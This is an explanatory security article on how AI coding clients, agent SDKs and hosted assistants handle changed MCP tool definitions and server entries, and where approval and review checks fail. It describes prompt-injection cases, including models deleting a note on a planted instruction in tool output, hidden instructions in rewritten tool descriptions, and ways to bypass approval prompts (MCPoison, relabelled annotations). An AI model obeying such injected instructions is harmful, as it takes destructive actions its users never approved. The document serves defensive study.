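Without an approval step, the model is the main remaining barrier to a harmful call. The same study gave agents built on four SDKs a list of notes that contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted it in a combined 479 of 960 runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never followed the instruction. The instruction was in a tool's output, so these results don't measure how models respond to a rewritten tool description, and stronger models might do better. But the SDKs did not block the deletion when a model attempted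 it.

The count of 32 overstates the problem for people who use the big commercial products, because it gives every client equal weight regardless of its number of users and excludes closed software. Yao and colleagues also paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with each client. With the 25 open-source applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, reduced this to 47.5%, about the figure expected if all seven ask for approval by default. The researchers had only documentation for those seven.

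Published accounts of Cline's default approval behavior conflict. In its advice on auto-approval, Cline recommended in May 2026 that users leave MCP off until they have a specific reason to turn it on, and it also told them to review tool calls before approving them. PolicyLayer stated in July that an empty `autoApprove` list, the default, means that every call needs manual approval. But the source-code reading published in November found no approval step in a fresh installation. Cline may have changed its default in between, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Cline was not among the seven clients that the researchers ran. Anyone relying on its approval dialog can check it by connecting a harmless server and asking for a deletion, as the researchers did with opencode.

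### Prompts that depend on annotations

By default, Codex asks for approval before a call unless the tool's annotations mark it as read-only and non-destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed environment. VS Code also skips approval for tools marked read-only. Because these annotations are part of the tool's definition, changing the definition can change whether either client asks.

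Servers write their own annotations, so a server could stop the dialogs for a tool by changing the tool's annotations in an update. Suppose a tool is first marked as destructive, and the user, who has never chosen "always allow", sees a dialog before each call. A new version then marks the tool as read-only. Once the client loads that version, the dialogs stop, even though the user has approved nothing new. With name-based approval, they stop only if the user has saved an approval. Yao and colleagues did not test this sequence.

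Relying on annotations spares the user a dialog for every search or file listing. A client could keep this benefit without letting a relabeled tool skip approval if it remembered the annotations it first saw and asked the user whenever a tool's label changed to a safer one.

### What a dialog before each call reveals

In clients that ask for approval, a user who never saves an approval sees a dialog before each call. This is much better than a silent call, because the user can refuse a command that looks wrong. But the dialog describes only the call, so it doesn't show the user that the tool's definition has changed.

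On one page, Microsoft asks VS Code users to review the tool's name and input parameters. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* adds the command, file or destination that the call will act on to that list. Neither page describes a dialog that shows the tool's current description or schema, or the version the user saw before.

Even if the Desktop Commander user had no saved approval, the dialog would show `execute_command` and a command, just as it did before the description changed. If the command looked reasonable, nothing would suggest that the tool's instructions had changed. In the WhatsApp attack, the dialog was for a different tool from the one that had changed.

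A schema widening is easier to spot. When the model sets `shell` to PowerShell, the argument appears among the parameters, but nothing marks it as new, so the user would have to remember that earlier calls didn't have it. The argument can also affect calls that omit it, because the server then uses a default. Ameur and colleagues note that the schema doesn't show defaults that a server computes or keeps in its own configuration. Two calls can therefore look identical in the dialog but do different things.

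Claude Code's auto mode, Cursor's Auto-review mode and VS Code's "Assisted permissions" now let a language model judge calls in place of the user. Such a model could catch a dangerous command that a tired person would approve, but it would need both the old and new definitions to recognise that the tool itself had changed.

Asking for approval more often would prevent many unapproved calls, but users would see many more dialogs. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive. Among the 25 applications, the share of destructive pairs that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The rest involve destructive tools whose annotations declare them safe. The calculation covers only tools that the researchers' automated search flagged as possibly destructive. Including tools the search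 missed raises the remaining share to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients.

Users would also be asked about harmless tools much more often. Among tools that the search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the application would ask in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. The study does not measure whether users read the dialogs.

The Cursor user whose allowlist entries never matched had to approve every call to an Atlassian server with about 30 tools, several of which were needed for a single ticket. People save approvals to avoid these repeated requests. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, classifies consent fatigue as an access-control problem and rug pulls as an identity and supply-chain problem. The two are closely connected in a client that looks up approvals by name, because a user tired of dialogs saves the approval that a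 rug pull later exploits. A dialog that appeared only when a definition had changed would interrupt the Atlassian user far less often and give them a reason to read the dialog.

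## When the approved server entry itself changes

Before a client can ask a server for its tools, it has to know how to start or reach that server. It reads this from a configuration entry. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* gives this example, for a server that controls a web browser:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "playwright": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@playwright/mcp@latest"]
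    }
  }
}
```

The entry has a name, `playwright`, and a command with its arguments. This command downloads and runs a package. An entry for a remote server has a web address instead of a command. Neither kind of entry contains tool definitions, because the server sends those only after the client connects.

Many coding clients ask the user to approve a server entry before they use it, separately from approving any tool. Approving the entry lets a program run on the user's computer, normally with the user's access to files and credentials, and the program starts before the model has called anything. Whoever runs the server can change the tool definitions, but anyone who can edit the configuration file can change the entry. Teams often keep that file in the project's shared repository, so one person's edit reaches the others when they next update their code.

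### MCPoison in Cursor

Cursor used to ask users to approve a server entry once, then saved the answer under the entry's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that it never checked the command or arguments again. If someone replaced the command under an approved name, Cursor ran the new command without a prompt each time the user opened the project. Check Point Research, the security group that published the report, named the flaw MCPoison.

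*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (MITRE, 2025) is the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the title, "server definitions" means configuration entries, not tool definitions. The entry reproduces Cursor's notice, which lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. Exploiting the flaw required either write access to a repository branch the victim was using or a way to write files on the victim's machine. On 4 August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

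The CVE record gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 8.8. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, a page by the makers of an MCP scanner, attributes the difference solely to the privileges the attacker is assumed to need.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the vulnerability, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that it fixed the flaw. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brought up a prompt, and the changed entry had no effect until the user accepted it.

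This check is blunt, since even a colleague tidying the file's formatting triggers a prompt. But it works without Cursor having to detect which edits are dangerous, and an attacker can't avoid the prompt by making a harmful edit look trivial.

Cursor had another flaw that summer, CVE-2025-54135 or "CurXecute". SecurityWeek explains that Cursor did not require approval when its agent created a new sensitive MCP file, so text with hidden instructions could lead the agent to write one. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the repository if they can get the user's own agent to tamper with an entry.

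### VS Code now trusts the whole project

VS Code used to have a similar safeguard. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* still said that users had to confirm their trust in a server after adding it or changing its configuration, unless they started it directly from the configuration file.

By November, the rule was different for entries that belong to a project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that servers in `.vscode/mcp.json`, or in `.mcp.json` at the top of the project folder, inherit Workspace Trust, the user's decision about whether to trust the whole folder. If the user trusts the folder, VS Code can run the project's tasks and other code, and can start those servers without a separate prompt. Changes to servers configured elsewhere, such as in the user's profile, can still trigger a new prompt.

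VS Code may therefore ask about an edit to a file that usually only the user can change, but not about an edit to one that the whole team can change. MCPoison was a problem with shared files. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends reviewing these files before trusting a repository, "including changes made by others". That review covers changes that already exist, but the user has to remember to check the file again after each later update.

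The command "MCP: Reset Trust" doesn't bring back the trust prompt for project servers, because it doesn't affect them. Users can't rely on turning off automatic server starts either, because sessions in the newer Copilot harness can still start the servers that those sessions manage.

### Claude Code remembers the server's name

In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from a project's `.mcp.json`. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* found that versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63, from early 2026, saved these approvals as a list of server names. Belt approved a harmless server called `helper`, changed the command under that name, and started a new session. Claude Code ran the new command without asking again.

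Cursor had fixed the same defect the previous summer. The first prompt showed the command and its arguments, but Claude Code kept no record of what the user had approved, so it had nothing to compare with the next version. Belt proposed saving a hash of the entry's command, arguments, environment variables, address and connection type.

Anthropic closed Belt's report as "informative", meaning it did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. Claude Code has since passed version 2.1.300, so anyone who depends on this result should repeat the test with a harmless change. Users can make Claude Code ask for approval again by running `claude mcp reset-project-choices`, which clears their saved answers about project servers.

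Another possible precaution is for users to copy a server entry they have reviewed from the shared `.mcp.json` into their private configuration for the project. If both define a server called `helper`, Claude Code uses the private entry in full, so later edits to the shared entry should have no effect. Anthropic says Claude Code also warns about entries with the same name but different endpoints, which could alert the user to some of those edits. However, the user also misses legitimate updates until they copy them across.

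Approval prompts don't help when nobody is there to answer them. Claude Code loads project servers without asking when a script runs it with the `-p` option, when a developer's program runs it through the Agent SDK, and in most cloud sessions. In these cases, users can block a server by name or start the session with `--strict-mcp-config`, which ignores `.mcp.json` and loads only the servers named in the command.

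### Whether trusting a folder covers later edits

In February 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported the same pattern to three vendors. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all loaded changed project configurations without asking for approval again once the user had trusted the folder. In Codex, the project file can also affect the sandbox and the approval policy, so an edit there could weaken other protections.

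All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a security flaw. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, with code review as the safeguard. OpenAI also argued that the user had already trusted the repository, and that asking for approval after each change could make people tired of prompts, especially if several developer tools did it at once. Google said the behaviour was intended.

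Mindgard replies that a person who trusts a folder in January has not knowingly accepted the work of a contractor who joins in July. A reviewer can also miss a one-word change to a command in a pull request that touches forty files. On prompt fatigue, Mindgard argues that prompts would be rare because these files often stay the same for months, but it gives no measurements.

The vendors are right that someone who can edit `.mcp.json` can often also edit the project's tests and build scripts, which run on colleagues' machines too. Checking server entries would not stop an attack through those files. But a developer may open an agent to help review a colleague's changes before running any of the project's code. If the agent starts a changed server at that point, the review comes too late to protect the developer.

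Automated reviews make this worse. The security firm Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub action enables project servers automatically. The action can therefore start a server from a pull request that nobody has accepted. In *TrustFall*, the firm advises against running Claude Code this way on machines that handle untrusted pull requests.

The argument from folder trust is also weaker for a client that asks about each server. Claude Code shows the user a server's command and asks for approval, which would be unnecessary if trusting the folder were enough. A user who approves the server can reasonably expect that approval to apply to the command they saw.

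How much a user agrees to also depends on the wording of the folder dialog. Adversa AI compared four command-line agents in spring 2026:

| Client | Does the folder dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

In all four, the preselected answer was to trust the folder. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned about project servers and let users trust a folder with MCP turned off. Adversa AI also found that a repository could include settings that approved its own servers once the user accepted the folder dialog, so the user might never see the separate question about each server.

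Anthropic also declined Adversa AI's report, but it has fixed several related flaws. In March 2026, Claude Code 2.1.53 stopped a project's settings from skipping the folder dialog. Since version 2.1.207, Claude Code also waits for that dialog before applying approvals from a local settings file in a folder the user has never trusted. These fixes make the user's first decision harder to bypass, but they don't make Claude Code ask again when an entry changes.

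Codex may need the least work to add such a check, because it already computes a fingerprint of the project configuration, according to Mindgard. It would have to save the fingerprint with the user's approval and compare it with a new one at the next start. Mindgard recommends including any scripts the configuration refers to. It also recommends that the prompt show the old and new versions and who committed the change, so the user can judge it.

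Company controls can have the same weakness as name-based approval. Copilot can restrict users to servers in an organisation's private registry, but GitHub acknowledges that this check uses only the server's name or ID, and that a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file. GitHub describes an allowlist in the company's managed settings file as more secure.

### What an unchanged entry can still deliver

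Cursor's fix would not have alerted a Desktop Commander user to the new `shell` argument, because an update through npx doesn't change the entry. The Playwright entry at the start of this section also stays the same whatever a new release contains, because it ends in `@latest`, which selects the newest release. An entry with a web address gives even less information, since the operator can replace everything behind that address.

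The table shows when a user would see a question in an interactive session, in a project they have already trusted.

| | Definitions unchanged | Definitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry unchanged | No question | No question about the change in VS Code or, according to its documentation, Claude Code; Cursor's documentation doesn't cover it |
| Entry changed | Cursor has asked since 1.3; VS Code can ask, but not about servers in the project's own files; Claude Code did not ask in Belt's tests | Same as on the left, and the question is about the entry only |

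When a client asks the user to approve a changed server entry, it can't show the new tool definitions because it hasn't yet started the server that will send them. If the user accepts the entry, approvals saved under a tool's name probably carry over, since tool names can stay the same when the command changes. The user may therefore be asked to approve the new command but not the tools it provides.

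Conversely, a client that checks only the definitions can miss a replaced program, which could send the same tool list as the original and do something harmful when it starts. Herkos says its scanner would miss the MCPoison attack because it compares tool descriptions and never reads the command. A client needs to check the command before it starts the server and the definitions after it receives them.

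For local packages, users can replace `@latest` with an exact version number. Updating the package then requires editing the entry, which triggers a new approval prompt in Cursor. The server can still change its tool definitions between launches without a new release, as Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server did. For a remote server, the entry usually has no version number to pin.

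## How agent frameworks and SDKs handle a changed list

Cursor and Claude Code are finished applications, and their makers decided when to show an approval dialog. Companies also build their own agents, for instance to answer customers or issue refunds overnight, and these may have no approval dialog. Their developers usually start from two kinds of library. An SDK sends and receives MCP messages. An agent framework runs the loop in which the model picks a tool, the program calls it, and the model reads the result. LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, despite the latter's name, are both agent frameworks.

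Agent frameworks and SDKs fetch tool definitions and pass them to the model. They mostly let the developer decide who approves a call and who is told when a definition changes. The official SDKs have no approval step by default, and in tests by Ameur and colleagues they sent calls that were valid only under a widened schema. An agent's response to a change therefore depends on a few settings and on whether the developer has written code to handle it.

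### From notification to model

The four main official SDKs have supported the July 2026 revision of MCP since its release, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced. Suppose a server rewrites a tool's description while an agent built on version 2 of the Python SDK is connected. Under the new revision, the agent hears about the change only if the developer's code has opened a subscription, perhaps like this:

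```python
async with client.listen(tools_list_changed=True) as changes:
    async for change in changes:
        latest = await client.list_tools()
        agent_tools = latest.tools
```

When the notification arrives, the SDK first deletes any cached copy of the tool list. It then passes the event to the loop, which requests the whole list from the server again, as the Model Context Protocol advises. The last line replaces the definitions the agent will give the model.

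No step compares the new description with the old one. The old definitions survive only in the developer's own variable, `agent_tools`, until the last line overwrites them. A careful developer could compare the two lists just before that, but the SDK doesn't do it for them. (Vercel's AI SDK has an optional check for this.)

In version 2 of the TypeScript SDK, the `listChanged` option opens the subscription, fetches the new list after each notification, and passes it to a function the developer supplies, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*. That function receives the new tools or an error, but not the old tools. Version 1 has a similar option. By default it waits 300 milliseconds before acting, according to Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias ListChangedOptions&lt;T&gt;*, so a burst of notifications need not cause a burst of requests. A developer can accidentally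 disable the version 2 option by registering a separate handler for the same notification after connecting, which replaces the SDK's own handler without warning.

A developer who does none of this gets no notifications from a server on the new revision, and the agent keeps using the definitions its code last fetched. If the code lists the tools only at start-up, the old description stays in use until the process restarts. If the code lists them before each model request, the new description can reach the model with no sign that it has changed.

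A subscription can also end while the agent is running. The developer's code then has to open a new one, and the server doesn't resend notifications the agent missed. The official guides disagree about when to resubscribe. The TypeScript example does so only if the connection dropped unexpectedly, not if the server closed the subscription deliberately. The Python guide recommends resubscribing and re-reading the list in either case, because a server may close a subscription just to reduce its load. The Python advice is safer for an agent that runs for days.

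### How long an SDK reuses a list

Version 2 of both SDKs caches tool lists by default, for as long as the server allows. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) counts a list as fresh while

```
now < t_received + ttlMs
```

Here `t_received` is when the client received the list, and `ttlMs` is the lifetime the server gave it, in milliseconds. Once that lifetime has passed, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. Expiry doesn't trigger a fetch, so an agent whose code never requests the list again never gets a new one.

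A server built with the official Python SDK gives its tool list a cache lifetime of zero unless the operator sets a longer one, so the client fetches the list from the server every time, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses* describes the same default for the TypeScript SDK. Both SDKs ignore any lifetime beyond 24 hours, and neither caches lists from servers on older protocol revisions unless the developer asks for it.

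A developer can request a fresh list at any time with `cache_mode="refresh"` in Python, or turn the cache off. The specification lets a client re-read the list early if a call fails unexpectedly, for example because the server no longer recognises the tool, but the Python SDK leaves this to the developer. The specification also lets a client keep using an expired list when it can't reach the server. The Python SDK raises an error instead.

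Restarting the agent normally clears the cache because it is held in memory, but a large deployment may keep the cache in a shared database such as Redis. Model Context Protocol's *client/responseCache* explains that, in the TypeScript SDK, reconnecting clears the built-in store but not one the developer supplied. A list in a developer-supplied store can therefore remain after a restart, up to the 24-hour limit.

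The Python SDK has a setting, off by default, that lets all users of a shared cache receive any list the server has marked "public". The guide warns that a server could mislabel one customer's data and leak it to the others. A server could also use the setting to spread a rug pull by sending a hostile definition in one session and marking it public. Other users would then receive the definition until it expired or was cleared.

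Clearing the cache does not change definitions already in the model's context. The agent must also send the new definitions, which can invalidate the provider's prompt cache. One remedy the Model Context Protocol suggests is to route every call through one generic tool, `call_tool`, so that the list sent to the provider never changes. The model then looks up each definition separately, but an outdated definition from an earlier lookup may remain in the conversation.

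### When frameworks fetch the list

The OpenAI Agents SDK requests the tool list from each server every time the developer's program runs the agent, according to OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)*. This can be slow with remote servers, so the developer can set `cache_tools_list=True` to reuse the first list. OpenAI recommends this only for definitions that rarely change, but its examples for remote servers turn the setting on, so a developer who copies them gets the cached list. The JavaScript edition has the same setting, according to OpenAI's code for version 0.8.3.

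To clear the cache, the developer calls `invalidate_tools_cache()`. The source code in OpenAI's *MCP Servers* shows that this only sets a flag, which makes the next request for the list go to the server. In that code, the cached list doesn't expire, and the SDK connects without a notification handler, so a change notification can't set the flag. The code is old and lacks two parameters that, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.1.0 added, so developers who rely on the cache may want to check how their own version handles notifications.

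Temporal, which makes software that keeps long-running programs going, has an integration for agents built with the Strands framework. By default, the integration lists the tools again on every agent turn. Temporal says this is because a server may restart during the job with tools added, removed or renamed. If the developer sets `cache_tools=True`, the agent lists the tools once at the start and uses that list until the job ends. LiveKit's framework for voice agents also stores the list, along with a "cache dirty" flag like OpenAI's, which starts out set.

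How long a client keeps a tool list also depends on the installed version of the MCP SDK. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, tested OpenAI Agents 0.22.0, LangChain MCP Adapters 0.3.2, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) 2.8.0 and Microsoft Agent Framework 1.17.0. Only the OpenAI release accepts version 2 of the Python SDK. The other three require version 1, so they can't use the lifetimes that servers now send, and a list lasts as long as the framework or the developer's code keeps it.

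Patodiya studied how these frameworks pass on tool results, not how often they re-read the tool list. A developer can check how often a framework re-reads it by running a small test server that prints a line whenever it receives a `tools/list` request, as the Python SDK's caching example does. If the line appears only once, at start-up, the agent is using a stored list.

### What an approval function receives

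Some frameworks let the developer write a function that approves or refuses each call. OpenAI's example for its Agents SDK defines a set called `SAFE_TOOLS` that contains one name, `read_project_metadata`. The function approves any call to a tool with that name and refers all other calls to a human reviewer. Because the function checks only the name, it has the same weakness as a stored approval in Claude Code or VS Code.

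The same framework gives the developer more information earlier, through a tool filter that decides which tools the model can see. The SDK passes the filter each tool rather than a proposed call. OpenAI's example checks only the name, and hides tools that start with `danger_` from an agent that reviews code. But a filter could also check the description and schema, and hide any tool that had changed since someone reviewed it. This makes the filter a better place than the approval function to check for changes. The filter applies only to servers that the developer's own program connects to.

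In some agents, the model writes a script that calls several tools. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, approving the script should not count as approving every call it makes, though an application may allow one named tool for that run. That permission would normally expire before an overnight change to the tool's definition.

### Tool lists inside an API conversation

OpenAI's Responses API can connect to MCP servers itself. It fetches the tool list and adds it to the response as an item called `mcp_list_tools`. The API doesn't fetch the list again while that item remains in the context of later requests, and OpenAI recommends keeping it there to reduce delay. The model can therefore work from the same definitions for the whole conversation. To get updated definitions, the developer has to send a request without the item, for example by starting a new conversation.

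This design produces stale definitions, but it also records exactly which definitions the model received. A developer who saves these items can compare tools across conversations.

The Responses API also asks for approval by default. The developer's program receives the tool's name and arguments, and each approval covers one call. Developers can turn off approval for a whole server or for tools they list by name. An exemption therefore still applies when a later conversation imports a new definition under the same name. OpenAI warns that servers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly and recommends logging the data sent to them. A separate setting, `allowed_tools`, blocks tools with new names but not a changed tool that keeps its old name.

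If the developer defers loading, the model at first sees only a label and description for the server. The developer writes both, so the server can't use them for a rug pull. The tool definitions still come from the server when the model looks for a tool.

OpenAI's newer Agents API discovers the tools and calls the server itself, so the developer's application doesn't have to handle individual calls. OpenAI's *MCP connections* explains how to limit the agent to named tools, but doesn't describe any notice when a tool's definition changes.

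| Product | When it fetches the list | How to get a fresh list | What the approval code receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Python and TypeScript SDKs, version 2 | When the developer's code asks, unless a cached list is still fresh | Refresh option; a notification also clears the cache | No approval step by default |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, 2026 guide | Every run, unless the developer turns caching on | `invalidate_tools_cache()` | For hosted tools, a request for one call; the example checks the name |
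| Temporal's Strands integration | Every turn, or once per job with caching on | Leave caching off | Not described |
| OpenAI Responses API, December 2026 | When the list is not already in the context | Leave out the old `mcp_list_tools` item | Tool and arguments |

### A refund agent overnight

Suppose a shop's agent has been handling customer complaints since the afternoon. It uses a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an `amount` that the description says is in cents. At two in the morning, the company that runs the tool's server updates it.

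The agent may still have a tool list it fetched earlier, as in a long Responses API conversation or a Temporal job with caching on, or it may fetch the list before every turn, which is Temporal's default. The table compares these two cases for several possible updates.

| Overnight change | Agent with yesterday's list | Agent that fetches the list again |
|---|---|---|
| The server removes the tool | The call fails | The model has no refund tool and may leave refunds undone |
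| The server renames `amount` to `amount_cents` and requires it | The call fails, if the server checks its arguments | The model uses the new name |
| `amount` is now in dollars, and only the description mentions it | The call succeeds, and 4000, meant as $40, pays out $4,000 | The model can read the new unit and send 40 |
| The server adds an optional `destination_account` | The model doesn't know about it | The model can send the money to another account |
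| The new description contains hostile instructions | The model doesn't see them | The model may follow them |

Only the first two changes produce an error, and only for the agent with the old list. The change of unit is much worse, because the schema still accepts the same numbers and every call appears to work. Fetching the list again prevents most of these accidents, but it also gives the model new powers and instructions without anyone's consent and without producing an error. The change of unit may cause trouble even after a fresh fetch, because yesterday's calls, with their amounts in cents, may remain in the conversation and the model may copy them.

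BigCommerce, which runs software for online shops, describes tools that appear or disappear during a session when a user's role or a feature setting changes. According to its *Agent Behavior for Tool Resynchronization*, written before the July revision, the company's server sent neither notifications nor a lifetime for the list. A call to a removed tool returned an error, but an agent learned of other changes only by fetching the list again. BigCommerce suggests fetching it at the start of each conversation turn, or about once a minute in long sessions. It also recommends telling users what they have gained or lost, such as access to their order history.

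An error helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Responses API puts the error in the record of the failed call, where the developer's program can find it. Since version 0.8.0, the OpenAI Agents SDK can by default show the error to the model and let the run continue. The model might then retry the call or tell the customer that no refund is possible, and the developer would see the error only by reading the logs. Version 0.17.4 added an optional recovery for calls to missing function tools, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.17.4*.

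Frameworks can also lose error information sent by the server. Some of the discrepancies Patodiya found involved the marker a server uses to indicate whether a call succeeded or failed. Google's ADK passed all the study's main tests.

Developers using the OpenAI Agents SDK can set `failure_error_function` to `None` so that a failed call stops the run. This is the better choice for an agent that pays out money, because it gives someone a reason to check the tool before the next refund.

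## Hosted assistants that keep a reviewed copy of the definitions

ChatGPT and other hosted assistants run the client on the provider's computers. The provider can store one copy of a server's tool definitions and give it to every user, even if the server later sends different definitions. A frozen snapshot is a reviewed copy that stays in use until someone accepts an update, unlike Claude Code's discovery cache, which nobody reviews. Tool calls still go to the live server, so a tool's behavior can change while its definition in the snapshot stays the same.

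OpenAI has separate rules for servers a company connects for its staff, plugins anyone can install from a public directory, and servers a developer connects for personal use. It changed the rule for public plugins in the second half of 2026, so many older answers about ChatGPT are now wrong.

### Company workspaces in ChatGPT

After an administrator approves a server for a workspace (the ChatGPT account that a company or school shares), ChatGPT uses a snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. Enterprise and Edu plans can let other members connect and test servers, but only administrators and owners can publish them.

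On those two plans, the administrator clicks "Refresh" in the app's settings to fetch the server's current tools, which OpenAI calls "actions". New actions start disabled. Changes to existing actions appear as a diff, which marks what changed between the old and new versions. Administrators on the Business plan can also refresh the list, but OpenAI describes the diff only among the Enterprise and Edu controls.

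ChatGPT's diff lets a person compare the old and new definitions before the model reads the new one. The instructions for the refresh button for Claude's connectors don't describe such a comparison. OpenAI says that it does not notify administrators when an app needs review, and that a failed call doesn't prompt the user to update. To catch changes, an administrator has to refresh regularly or ask the server's operator to announce each release.

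### Three changes to one tool

Suppose a company has connected its help desk to ChatGPT, and the snapshot includes this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "description": "Create a ticket in the support queue.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "body"]
  }
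}
```

The help desk's developer adds an optional argument, `notify_email`, which sends a copy of the ticket to any address. The reviewed copy of the definition doesn't include it, so the model keeps sending a title and a body, which the server still accepts. OpenAI gives a new optional parameter as an example of a change after which calls may continue to work.

Staff can't use the new feature yet, but this also prevents the model from using it to send a ticket to an outsider. The argument is authority-bearing in Ameur and colleagues' sense, and an approval saved under the tool's name would cover it without anyone reviewing it. In an Enterprise workspace, an administrator sees the argument in the diff and can consider whether tickets should leave the company this way.

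Suppose the developer instead adds a required argument, `project_id`. The model leaves it out, and a server that checks its arguments rejects every call. Nobody can file a ticket through ChatGPT until an administrator refreshes the actions and publishes the update. The error doesn't prompt anyone to do this, so a user has to report the problem and the administrator has to work out the cause. The developer could prevent the outage by accepting tickets without a project for a while and putting them in a general queue.

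A rewritten description doesn't cause this problem, because the old calls remain valid. If the new text contains hidden instructions, as in the WhatsApp attack, the snapshot keeps them from reaching the model. But the new text might also be a legitimate warning that tickets are now public and must not include customers' names. The model, still working from the old description, would keep putting names in public tickets, and no error would prompt anyone to check for an update.

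A hostile developer could add a required argument and a harmful description to a tool in the same update. The new argument breaks the tool, users complain, and an administrator opens the diff in a hurry to get the tool working again. OpenAI explains how to turn an action on or off, but not how to accept its new schema while keeping its old description, so the administrator may have to either accept the whole update or leave the tool broken.

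### Public plugins and daily scans

OpenAI itself reviews public plugins because anyone can install them from the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex. A developer who submits a plugin that connects to a server provides five test cases that the plugin should handle, three in which it should not act, a video, and a test account if users have to sign in. The review team uses these to test the plugin before it can appear in the directory.

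Software handles most of the review of later changes to the tools. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans the server daily and makes eligible updates available once they pass automated checks. The developer can also request a scan immediately after changing the server.

Each scan compares the tools' descriptions, schemas and annotations with the published versions. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a note-taking plugin whose developer makes three changes at once:

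| Change on the server | What users get |
|---|---|
| Adds `create_note` | Nothing until the tool passes the checks |
| Lets `search` accept a `folder` | The old `search` until the new definition passes, then the new one automatically |
| Deletes `archive_note` | The tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion |

The checks apply to each tool separately. If `create_note` passes and the `search` update doesn't, users get the new tool and continue searching without folders. An incomplete check doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found no problems so far. When OpenAI holds an update, the developer can see both the held and live versions in the submission portal.

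Until the new definition passes review, the model writes calls based on the old one while the server runs the new code. OpenAI tells developers to keep the old input schema working during this time and, if a change breaks it, to undo the change on the server rather than wait for a review.

Under these rules, renaming a tool could make it temporarily unavailable. A scan would presumably treat the rename as a deletion and an addition, removing the old name immediately while the new one waited for its checks. Developers can avoid this gap by adding the tool under its new name and deleting the old one only after the new one is live.

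Server-wide instructions also have to pass checks before they take effect. Otherwise, a hostile developer could get around the review by moving harmful text from a tool's description into those instructions. Developers also can't move a published plugin to a different host. They have to submit a new plugin, so they can't switch an approved listing to another company's server unnoticed.

A developer who disagrees with a finding can appeal to the review team, which considers all the held tool changes from that scan together. Automatic updates stop during the appeal, so a dispute over one description can delay unrelated fixes. The developer can also withdraw the appeal, correct the server and request another scan. OpenAI says this is usually faster if the finding was valid.

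Serving everyone from a stored copy also prevents the targeted rug pull that Invariant Labs warned about. A public plugin's server can't give OpenAI's scanner a harmless definition and then give a victim a different one, because the victim's definition comes from OpenAI.

The protection depends on what the checks catch, and OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of what they look for. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Submit plugins* mentions annotation problems as one kind of finding. A description that tells the model to send files to a stranger should be fairly easy to flag. An optional `notify_email` parameter is harder to flag because many legitimate tools have one and its risk depends on who is using it.

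When an update passes OpenAI's review, the new definition automatically replaces the old one. OpenAI doesn't mention notifying the plugin's users, so for them this is still a silent reload.

Users' permission settings probably stay in place after the update too. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. People with personal accounts can set this for all apps or for one app, while administrators control the defaults in Business and Enterprise workspaces. None of these settings refers to a particular version of a tool, and OpenAI doesn't mention resetting them when a definition changes.

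### The rule before autumn 2026

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still described a stricter process for public plugins. To change a snapshot, the developer had to scan the server again, submit a new version for review, and publish it after approval. By 5 November, the instructions described daily scans instead. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the switch, so the exact date is unclear.

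Many forum answers describe the old process. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had changed one tool description after publication, and neither reconnecting nor reinstalling the plugin made the change appear. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that this was expected and that the developer needed to submit a new version. Today, the developer would only need to wait for a scan or request one, and the change would appear if the new description passed.

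OpenAI had already announced in *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* that developers could change a widget's code without another review. Widgets are the small interfaces that a plugin can show in a conversation. Developers still have to submit a new version to change the plugin's listing or its skills, which are packaged instructions for the model.

### Personal connections in developer mode

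Developers can connect a server to their own ChatGPT account through developer mode. When they manually refresh the connection in its settings, ChatGPT fetches new tools, descriptions and server instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. Developers can turn individual tools on or off, but OpenAI doesn't describe a diff or a review by anyone else.

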